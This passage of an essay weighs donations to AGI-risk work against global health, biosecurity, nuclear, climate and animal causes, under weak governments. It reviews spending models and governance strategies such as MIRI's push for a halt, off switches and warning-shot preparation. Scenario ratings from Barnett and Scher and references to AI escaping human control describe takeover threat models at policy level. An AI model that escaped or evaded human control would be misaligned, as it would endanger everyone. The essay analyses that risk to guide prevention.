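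Private donors cannot fill the gap left by the USAID cuts. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment for 2026 is about two and a half times the $397 million GiveWell directed in 2024, but it is small beside USAID's old budget. GiveWell's best charities save a life for very roughly $5,000. In late 2025, GiveWell was prepared to fund programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which it originally based on giving cash to poor households. The aid cuts should leave more programmes above that threshold, although they also closed clinics and ended supply programmes that some charities relied on.

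**Pandemic preparedness** is a more mixed case because donors can pay for better masks, research on germ-killing light and cheaper ways to detect new pathogens, but vaccinating a country takes a government. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Private funding is growing quickly from a low base. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Estimates of what the next dollar achieves are mostly judgements, though there is more history to base them on than there is for AGI.

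**Nuclear war** is the cause where private work depends most on governments, because only states have the weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Philanthropists have also pulled back. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In 2025 the grantmaker Longview helped start a $10 million Nuclear Consortium to revive the field, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The $10 million is about 0.5% of what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

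Nuclear work is very neglected, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what another million dollars would do. The best precedent for funding it is from 1991, when two American senators drew on research funded by the Carnegie Corporation as they set up a programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The research would have achieved much less if the senators had ignored it.

Work on **climate change** depends less on governments once a clean technology becomes cheap. German and Chinese subsidies helped make solar panels affordable, and people now buy them to save money. Technologies that still cost more than fossil fuels need subsidies or rules, and the United States has withdrawn much of its support. It cut tax credits for clean energy in July 2025 and left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

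Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated in 2018 that the Clean Air Task Force, an American advocacy group, could prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for about a dollar or less. Founders Pledge assumed that the group could influence policy, which is harder when a government is abandoning climate policy.

**Farmed animal welfare** has relied little on governments. Campaigners persuade supermarkets and restaurants to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which companies can do without a law. Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated in 2019 that each dollar spent on such campaigns improved 9 to 120 years of chicken life. Laws would make the companies' promises harder to break, but governments have been unreliable. The European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing a ban on cages, and in July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California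 over its egg rules. Because campaigners already expected little from governments, such failures change the value of an extra dollar less here than in the other causes.

| Cause | What private work needs from governments | Probable effect of weaker governments on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Permission and basic local services | Higher where rich countries cut aid, lower where clinics close |
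| Pandemic preparedness | Little for research, a lot for vaccination and stockpiles | Higher for protective equipment, lower for national plans |
| Nuclear war | Almost everything | Mostly lower |
| Climate change | Subsidies or rules until clean technology is cheap | Lower for advocacy, similar for nearly competitive technology |
| Farmed animals | Little where companies cooperate | Similar |
| AGI risk | Little for cheap safety methods, a lot for slowdowns and treaties | Higher or lower, depending on the work |

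These judgements are rough, but they suggest that pessimism about governments in general favours global health at least as much as AGI work. Weak governments strengthen the case for AGI work only if they make a donor's best alternative worse, and that alternative is likely to be one that works well even when governments are weak. For example, if a donor would otherwise buy bed nets, evidence that nuclear diplomacy is hopeless should hardly affect their choice.

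### Payoffs that AGI might overtake

A high AGI risk makes slow projects in other causes less valuable, because a catastrophe could happen before they pay off, but the effect is smaller than it may sound. If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before a project pays off, its expected value falls by 20%. That moves AGI work ahead only if the project was less than 25% better than AGI work to begin with, and estimates of marginal value often differ between causes by a factor of ten or more.

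The loss also depends on when the benefit arrives. Suppose the 20% risk is spread evenly over 25 years and continues at the same rate afterwards. A bed net that saves a child within five years loses about 4% of its expected value, while a climate project that pays off in 50 years loses 36%. Growiec and Prettner use the same reasoning in reverse in their model of AI risk, where a constant risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an asteroid, works like a higher discount rate.

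For someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument is much stronger. If the chance of catastrophe before the payoff is 99%, a slow project keeps only a hundredth of its value. But at that level of risk, small efforts on AGI barely raise the chance of success either, because that chance follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom.

AGI could also make slow projects unnecessary by solving their problems first, for example by finding a cheaper source of clean energy, growing meat without animals or designing better vaccines. This possibility can reduce a project's expected value more than the risk of catastrophe does. If there is a 20% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe before a project produces results and a 40% chance that it solves the problem first, the project keeps only 40% of its expected value. AGI work is then better than alternatives that seemed up to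 two and a half times as valuable before accounting for these possibilities.

Weak governments are a reason to doubt that second discount. An invention solves a problem only if people use it, and measles still kills about 100,000 people a year despite a cheap vaccine from the 1960s. AGI could also make other dangers worse. Growiec and Prettner point out that it might enforce nuclear disarmament, but might instead make nuclear escalation easier or design deadly pathogens.

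### Jones's model of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much a whole society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, starting from the American response to COVID-19. The United States lost about 4% of a year's GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Jones accepts that the analogy has many limits, but if the risk from AI is larger than 0.3%, it would be odd to spend almost nothing on it.

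American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year of GDP per head, which Jones puts at $85,000. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to over 5% of income a year. People should pay at most that much to remove the whole risk, and less to remove only part of it.

To allow for this, Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. There is a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending beforehand reduces it. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

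s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness) × (remaining risk) × (value of life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

His fuller model starts with a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The next table gives some of his results. All rows except the last assume that people care only about themselves.

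| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

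Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but in 33% of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages seem inconsistent with the model's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000 and lowers their chance of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million for each life saved, four times the value Jones puts on a life. The reason seems to be that his equation includes the cost of one year's spending but the benefit of ten. If all ten years of costs are included, the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline case is zero.

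Large spending can still be right if money reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. He assumes that removing half of the removable risk would take an entire year's GDP, about $29 trillion in the United States. If 1% of that sum were enough, the best spending level under the corrected calculation would be about 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years. That is around $150 billion a year in the United States alone, roughly 80 times what philanthropists worldwide expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

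The case for spending much more depends heavily on how well the money works, and government competence affects that. In the table, the best share is below the baseline when money is very effective, because an effective government needs less of it to do the job. The best share is also below the baseline when money is rather ineffective, because a wasteful government finds less that is worth buying. Jones calculates that the best amount would be zero if spending were a fifth as effective as in his baseline. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

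### What risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner ask two other questions. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all humanity, and ask how much extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and shares humanity's goals, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but if its goals are wrong, everyone may die at once. The planner accepts a risk of up to

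p = 1 − (welfare without the takeover) ÷ (welfare after a safe takeover)

The highest acceptable risk then depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. In the central case, the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and extra consumption adds less and less welfare, up to a limit. The highest acceptable risk is then 0.28%. If instead every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (a logarithmic scale), the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%.

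The low acceptable risk of 0.28% also depends on the level of consumption at which life in the model is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which leaves them very little to gain from growth. If the multiple were 50 and everything else stayed the same, the acceptable risk would rise to about 9%.

The answer to the second question is less sensitive. On the logarithmic scale, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using 50 instead of 47,000 lowers this only to about 75%. The planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years.

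These are prices for removing the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner do not estimate whether any amount of money could do that. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety holds only if there is some effective way to spend more.

### What a private donor can take from these models

Both models describe a competent planner who acts for everyone, but a private donor works in a world without one. Growiec and Prettner let their planner refuse to build dangerous AI. They note that in reality a few political leaders and company heads may decide, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks or feel that their rivals leave them no choice. A donor can't veto that decision, so knowing that the highest acceptable risk is 0.28% helps her argue for a law but not choose what to fund.

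The models do carry over in one way, because they give a reason for thinking that the work governments leave undone is valuable.

But a project can be well worth its cost to society and still be a poor choice for a donor. A planner who cares only about Americans should pay up to $10 million to save one American life. Extinction would kill about 24 people worldwide for every American, so a project that prevents it at that price saves a life for about $400,000 if everyone counts. GiveWell's charities save one for roughly $5,000, so the weakest project the planner should fund saves about 80 times fewer lives per dollar.

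A donor can use the $5,000 figure to compare AGI work with global health. At that figure, $1 million spent on global health saves 200 lives. To save as many in expectation, $1 million spent on AGI work would have to lower the chance of extinction, which would kill eight billion people, by one in 40 million. The $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to spend on AI safety in 2026 would have to lower it by about one in 22,000, or 0.005 percentage points, to match global health on average.

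If the baseline risk is 10%, the year's spending has to remove only about 1/2,000 of it, which seems quite achievable. If the risk is 0.12%, as the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought, the spending has to remove about 1/25 of it. That is a lot for one year's work to achieve, particularly if governments may ignore it. If a project succeeds only when governments apply it, and there is a 20% chance they will, it must be five times as good in other respects to pass the same test.

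### Whose lives count

The test above counts only people alive today, and by that test AGI work may do more or less good than other causes. Counting future people as well makes a smaller reduction in risk enough. If surviving AGI gives a 10% chance of a future with 100 times as many people as are alive now, the expected number of future people lost to extinction is ten times the present population. Adding them to the people alive today means that $1 million needs to lower the risk by only one in 440 million to match the same health spending. The added benefit is smaller if a high risk of extinction returns every century, because the long future is then unlikely.

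People disagree about whether AGI work can be the top priority without counting those future people. In an online discussion in 2025, one critic argued that anyone can care about extinction, but that a person probably has to care about the distant future to rank it above all other causes. The critic thought animal welfare campaigns looked much more cost-effective in the near term, and that GiveWell's charities probably did too. Another participant replied that campaigns to pause AI might give everyone an extra year for a few billion dollars, perhaps about a dollar per year of healthy life.

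That estimate assumes that everyone would otherwise die and that the campaign would succeed. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the campaign has a 10% chance of securing the pause, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the campaign's chance is 1%, the cost is $500. Saving a child for $5,000 costs about $100 per year of life if the child lives another 50 years. So on the present-people view, which cause ranks higher can depend on whether governments are 10% or 1% likely to respond to a campaign.

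People alive today also have something to lose from delay. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Jones (2025) describes a choice between normal growth and AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who gain little from extra wealth would accept a risk of 2% or less. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases such as cancer, even they would accept about 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI.

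About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.4% chance of killing everyone alive. A donor who cares only about present people should therefore want a slowdown to reduce the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points for each year it lasts, while one who cares equally about all future people would accept a much smaller reduction. Donors who care only about present people thus have more reason to prefer safety methods that don't slow AI down, which also tend to depend less on governments.

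Counting animals can change which cause is the best alternative to AGI work. Šimčikas estimates that campaigns such as those for cage-free housing affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. At a cost of $5,000 to save one child, the same money would affect 45,000 to 600,000 chicken years. Someone who gives even a small weight to a chicken's suffering may therefore find that AGI work has to do more good per dollar than cage-free campaigns, rather than bed nets, to be the best choice.

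### How advisers and funders divide their effort

80,000 Hours began ranking AI as the most pressing problem in 2016 but continued to cover many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that the organization would put its active effort into AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was still time to influence laws and norms before they were set. It kept its older articles online and continued to list other jobs on its job board, though with a higher bar, but planned to do little or no research on careers in other causes.

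80,000 Hours (2026) set out a similar strategy a year later. It calls the largest risks from AI, including AI-enabled biological weapons and extreme concentration of power, the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It points out that only a few thousand people work on these risks, compared with millions on conventional social issues, and says it would change its focus if it no longer thought AI came first.

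80,000 Hours makes a case for AGI work that does not rely on governments failing. One of its reasons is that the laws and institutions for AI are still forming, so people can shape them. This assumes that governments will respond at least sometimes. A reader who expects them to ignore all advice should give that reason less weight, but the small number of people in the field would still count in favour of the work.

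The first critic in the 2025 discussion was disappointed despite working on AI full-time, and thought there was too much uncertainty for a central organisation to back one cause. The critic cited a survey in which about 30% of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, said they would not have joined if it had not focused on the cause they cared about most. A staff member replied that an organisation should act on its beliefs when the evidence changes, but admitted that the decision could prove a mistake, for example by driving away people who might later have helped. 80,000 Hours accepted that its choice would leave other causes more neglected, and did not think everyone should work on AI.

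Coefficient Giving still spreads its money across AI, global health, biosecurity and farmed animal welfare. It reports that its total giving grew by more than half in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money.

In *Worldview diversification*, Coefficient Giving gives each moral view a share of the money according to how credible it finds that view overall. It does this rather than rank everything by a single ratio because moral views can disagree about what kind of thing matters. It admits that this fails to do the most good by any one standard. Diminishing returns are also a practical reason to spread money.

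A funder like this should respond to bad news about governments mostly by changing how it spends money within each share. It might move AGI grants from treaty design to cheap safety methods, or health grants towards programmes that lost American aid. It has less reason to move money from preventing malaria deaths to protecting people who might live in a thousand years, because it doesn't think the two should be compared on one scale.

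Some critics think too much of this depends on one organisation. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* points out that AI safety has several other funders and that the Gates Foundation gives far more to global health than either Coefficient Giving or GiveWell. But Coefficient Giving leaves much of its own health funding to GiveWell, so GiveWell is not really independent of it. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* reports a similar worry, that one mistake in a dominant funder's methods could affect everything it supports, though its writer holds this worry only weakly.

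Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and find no evidence for some critics' claim that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. Coefficient Giving greatly increased funding for both AGI work and global health in 2026, so the money for AGI work did not simply come out of global health.

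Philanthropic money for AI safety was set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do less than a third as much good as a year earlier, unless the danger grew or better projects appeared. GiveWell also has much more to spend, but it is a small part of global health funding, and governments have withdrawn far more from global health than private donors have added. So even if AGI work was twice as good as global health in early 2025, it may not be now.

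## Whether to improve governments, work around them or wait

Someone who chooses to work on AGI risk can try to improve weak governments, campaign for one policy that would matter more than all the others, or prepare plans for when officials want them. She can also wait until it is clearer what would help.

### What better government is worth

In the earlier model, g is the chance that governments act adequately, d is the chance that direct work yields adequate safety methods, and w is the share of scenarios in which either is enough. The value of better government follows in the same way as the value of direct work:

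value of an extra point of g = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)d

If g is 0.2 and d is 0.3, an extra percentage point of each adds the following to the chance of survival, in percentage points:

| Share of scenarios in which either is enough (w) | Extra point of g | Extra point of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

When survival usually takes both, it is better to strengthen the weaker of the two, which here is government, and when either is usually enough, the stronger. The gap is small because g and d are close. If d were 0.6 and w were 0.3, an extra point of g would be worth 0.54, and an extra point of d would still be worth 0.38.

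Differences in cost could easily reverse this ranking. In the first row, improving government loses its advantage if a point of g costs about 11% more than a point of d. If success follows a logistic curve, a point of g may well cost more, because g starts lower. An effort that raises the odds of success by a tenth adds about 1.6 points to g but about 2 points to d, so it does slightly more good when spent on direct work. But governments have budgets and legal powers that no charity has, and a cheap reform might change how they use them.

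A more capable government doesn't always mean a higher g, either, since its leaders may use better staff to win a race to AGI.

### Preparing governments to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the ability to regulate well later. They start from the possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written today would probably be wrong. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible laws take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

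They recommend measures that cost companies little:

- *Reports to government.* The Biden administration proposed a rule under which AI companies would have reported their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule under Trump.
- *Protection for whistleblowers.* Employees could tell a government office about a serious danger even if their company had broken no law.
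- *More technical staff than governments need now.* The United States could keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency.
- *Conditional rules.* These would take effect only if something specified happened, for example if a model passed a test of its ability to help make biological weapons.

Winter and Bullock think an agency should define which models a law covers, because it can change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. California's SB 1047 illustrates why this matters. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it.

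They also think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being useless, because the transition to such AI matters so much. That reasoning suits a government with a large budget better than a small donor, who could fund something more likely to help.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because they fear that a government would use them against its opponents. They give the recent example of the US Department of War, which appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. But a government might need such powers to shut down dangerous systems quickly, and RAND's players doubted that it could do so. The preparation Winter and Bullock recommend could therefore leave officials well informed about an emergency but unable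 to stop it.

### Whether outsiders can raise competence

There is better evidence that outsiders can change what governments do than that they can make governments competent. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their report influenced a less strict law, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, but it is harder to say whether it has made any AI system safer.

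Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire technical experts when it tries. Winter and Bullock report that two governments from different parties set the institute a performance target for recruiting researchers from leading AI companies, but don't claim that this has reduced the danger.

Specialists may matter less than the general quality of a civil service, as the COVID-19 studies suggested, and a few dozen AI experts can do little to improve that quality.

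New staff also improve only some parts of government competence. In the earlier invented example, governments had about a 7% chance of success overall. If better staff raised the chances of noticing the danger and of carrying out effective measures to 90% each, the overall chance would rise to 17%. That is a large improvement, but better staff would leave poor coordination unchanged.

The American elections of November 2026 gave outsiders an unusual opportunity. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republican senators would be enough if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate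 and up to 40 in the House.

Wiblin thinks overriding a veto of a strong AI law would be very hard, but he expects some narrower measures to win far more than 60 votes in the Senate. Both parties want to stop China from stealing AI models, and they may also agree on protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents to Congress. So the laws most likely to pass in 2027 resemble Winter and Bullock's preparations more than a halt to AI development.

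### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has moved from technical research to campaigning for a halt. In 2013, when it asked how policy-makers would handle AGI, it was turning to mathematical research on how to make AI safe. In 2017 it started another, more practical research programme, but in December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had largely failed. MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back its technical research around then and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023.

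In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explains that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a long time. The public and politicians had taken its warnings better than it expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

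MIRI made this change mainly because every other plan it knew of looked worse, rather than because it had gained faith in governments. It still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us".

A pessimist about governments can still reasonably choose to work on them, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance of learning to control AGI in the time they have. A halt would give them decades and raise that chance to 40%, but governments have only a 5% chance of agreeing to one. Doubling the chance of a halt would raise the chance of survival by 1.95 percentage points, while doubling the researchers' chance of success without a halt would raise it by 0.95 points, so campaigning for a halt would do about twice as much good. But if researchers had a 5% chance of succeeding without a halt, doubling that chance would add 4.75 points, compared with 1.75 for doubling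 the chance of a halt. MIRI's choice therefore depends on its belief that quick technical success is almost hopeless.

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It fears that the usual political compromises would turn a strong law into a useless one, so it has decided to state its views bluntly, even if some officials stop listening. It notes that plenty of other groups are already more diplomatic. In the meantime, it asks for an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and procedures that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

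One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new strategy and argued that the organisation was best at research. This person expected little from regulation in the next one to three years and recommended technical work to support safety standards, aimed at companies and governments' scientific advisers. A reader worried that MIRI would put people off technical research without influencing politics.

Another critic rejected the premise, putting the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%. He expected AI to benefit most people alive today, and complained that MIRI's theory made no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. At that level of risk, anyone who cares mainly about present people would find it hard to justify a halt lasting decades, since it would deny those people the benefits of AI as well as sparing them the danger.

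### Four strategic scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and compares a halt with the main alternatives. It represents the views of MIRI's technical governance team, not of MIRI as a whole.

In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and later use them, possibly for decades. In a **US National Project**, the American government takes over AI development and races to superintelligence, then uses its lead to control what other countries build. Under a **Light-Touch** approach, private companies keep developing AI with little interference, much as they did in 2025. Under **Threat of Sabotage**, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects.

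Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger the four involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements and reflect the team's view that AI will probably escape control unless development stops. Someone who expects ordinary safety work to succeed would rate the risk of losing control lower in the two scenarios with rapid development.

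The scenarios also demand different kinds of competence. A national project needs one very capable state that can stay ahead, keep its secrets, avoid a war and then use enormous power responsibly. Sabotage needs little trust, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing and interfere in time. Companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. A halt demands the most coordination, which has been the weakest part of governments' record on AI.

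Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be difficult to achieve. But they rate each scenario as if governments had already chosen it, so the ratings don't account for how likely that choice is. A donor could agree with every rating and still decide that a halt is too unlikely to be worth campaigning for.

The off switch partly answers that concern, because governments can build it without first agreeing that AI might kill everyone. Its monitoring of computer chips would also help them find terrorists or enforce a smaller agreement. Barnett and Scher also point out that some work is useful in several scenarios. Better security for AI models, for example, would help with both a halt and a national project.

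Campaigning for a halt can also backfire, because campaigners have to persuade politicians that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful, and a politician who believes this may want to build it first. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

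Some politicians did take up the idea of a ban that month. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links bills in the United States and Britain to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and ban creating superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British bill, from member of Parliament Alex Sobel, would also make Britain lead efforts to reach an international ban. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, campaigns for such bans and has given its own draft bill to congressional offices.

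Neither bill was close to becoming law. Trump could veto the American one, and a bill from an individual British MP rarely passes without the government's support. Five months earlier, Winter and Bullock had written that a treaty prohibiting the most advanced AI development had no realistic chance in the near future. They may still be right, but legislators had at least begun to propose such measures.

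### Preparing for a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts decision-makers to a larger danger. People who expect governments to do little until one happens can prepare in the meantime.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why preparation can matter so much. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and found that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. A *policy window* opens when something, such as a disaster or an election, brings them together. It usually closes soon, so people who have a proposal ready have a large advantage over those who start writing one after the event.

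In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of public transport offered it as an answer to traffic jams, then pollution, then energy shortages, as each became a problem that politicians cared about. Similarly, a researcher might draft rules for shutting down a rogue AI agent years before anyone in government wants them.

The value of preparation depends on how likely a warning shot is. Suppose that governments would have a 30% chance of acting adequately after one if nobody had prepared, and a 50% chance if somebody had. Preparation then raises g by 10 percentage points if a warning shot has a 50% chance of coming before AGI, but by only 2 points if that chance is 10%. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly, as Wei Dai did, should consider a warning shot fairly unlikely.

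MIRI supports laying this kind of groundwork, but some campaigners worry that people will use waiting for the next incident as an excuse to delay. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The two positions are compatible if advocates can offer politicians the same draft law today and again after an incident.

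A more serious objection is that frightened governments pass bad laws. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. The government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Act did not authorise. Many of the Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent.

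After an AI incident, officials might blame a rival country and speed up their own programme. They might also ban something harmless because it resembled the cause. These dangers are a reason to prepare more carefully, since a crisis will probably produce some law whether or not anyone has a good draft ready. They also mean campaigners shouldn't treat every burst of political attention as progress.

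### Giving extra weight to an early arrival

If AGI arrives in two years, only people working now can help, while a 30-year wait would give many others time to contribute, probably with better knowledge. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded that an early arrival may deserve more preparation than it gets, even from people who consider it unlikely.

He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the following 50 years ("later"). With diminishing returns, an extra year of work does more good on a problem that will receive little work in total. His first model multiplies three ratios:

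value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (usefulness of today's soon work ÷ usefulness of today's later work) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the other, though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

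Cotton-Barratt gave one reply himself. Work today can attract people who do more work later, which favours scenarios that leave time for the field to grow. In his second model, doing 1% more work now keeps the total 1% higher for ever. The time remaining then no longer matters, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. Researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the sooner one, so the ratio was 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. That makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the sooner one.

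He thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates were also very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

Beliefs about timing have changed a lot since 2015. When MIRI polled its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or later and the other estimates stay the same, the first model gives a ratio of 15 and the second a ratio of 3, so both favour early scenarios. But the other estimates have probably changed too, because many more people now work on AI that may arrive soon.

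Another objection comes from the logistic success curve. Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, so that the first efforts on a neglected problem do the most good. But if AGI came early, researchers and governments might be so unprepared that the chance of success was only 1%. If the chance were 20% in a later scenario, a small effort that improved the odds by the same proportion would raise it by about 16 times as much. This could easily outweigh the advantage of 3.3.

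The timing argument also affects what kind of help to give governments. A programme that takes five years to train good officials won't help if AGI arrives in three. Someone preparing for an early arrival should work with the officials already in office or find methods that don't depend on government officials. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends a mixture of approaches, because the same risk can call for different work in different periods.

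### The case for letting governments react

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks it would be a mistake to pass ambitious laws early, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to want something before the government does it.

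Ball's main worry is that early rules are hard to undo. Lawmakers may choose the wrong problem, such as AI escaping control, when the real danger is a few companies becoming too powerful. His example is models that anyone can download and change, which might prevent that concentration of power or might turn out to be terrible. If early safety rules made such models too expensive to offer, the law could help to create the concentration of power he fears.

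One good reply to this is Winter and Bullock's point about lead times, since a government can react quickly only if it already has the staff and information. Another is that having no law can also become permanent. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. Winter and Bullock think that if the ban had passed, Congress would have been unlikely to repeal it or to replace the state laws with federal ones. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it may be slow to react even when voters want it to.

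Reacting also works only if people survive the first serious failure. It works for the gradual problems that Paul Christiano expected, but not for a sudden loss of control from which nobody could recover.

Ball accepts some of this. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after AI models had become better at reasoning. He also thinks that governments are well placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes, which markets and insurance may not handle. While in government, he worked on rules to have synthetic DNA companies check their customers' orders. He therefore disagrees fairly little with Winter and Bullock, who make much the same argument against detailed early rules, and much more with MIRI.

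One way to decide what should wait is to compare the harm each mistake would do. A useless reporting rule wastes a few companies' time. An unnecessary worldwide halt could be terrible, since people would die of diseases that AGI might have cured. But failing to halt when it was necessary could kill everyone. So Ball's argument is weak against reporting rules and much stronger against a halt, unless the risk is high enough to justify one.

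### Dividing effort when competence is uncertain

Suppose a donor thinks g is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. She can fund safety methods that companies will adopt voluntarily, for which an extra point of d is worth 1 − g, or methods that companies will adopt only if governments require them, for which an extra point is worth g.

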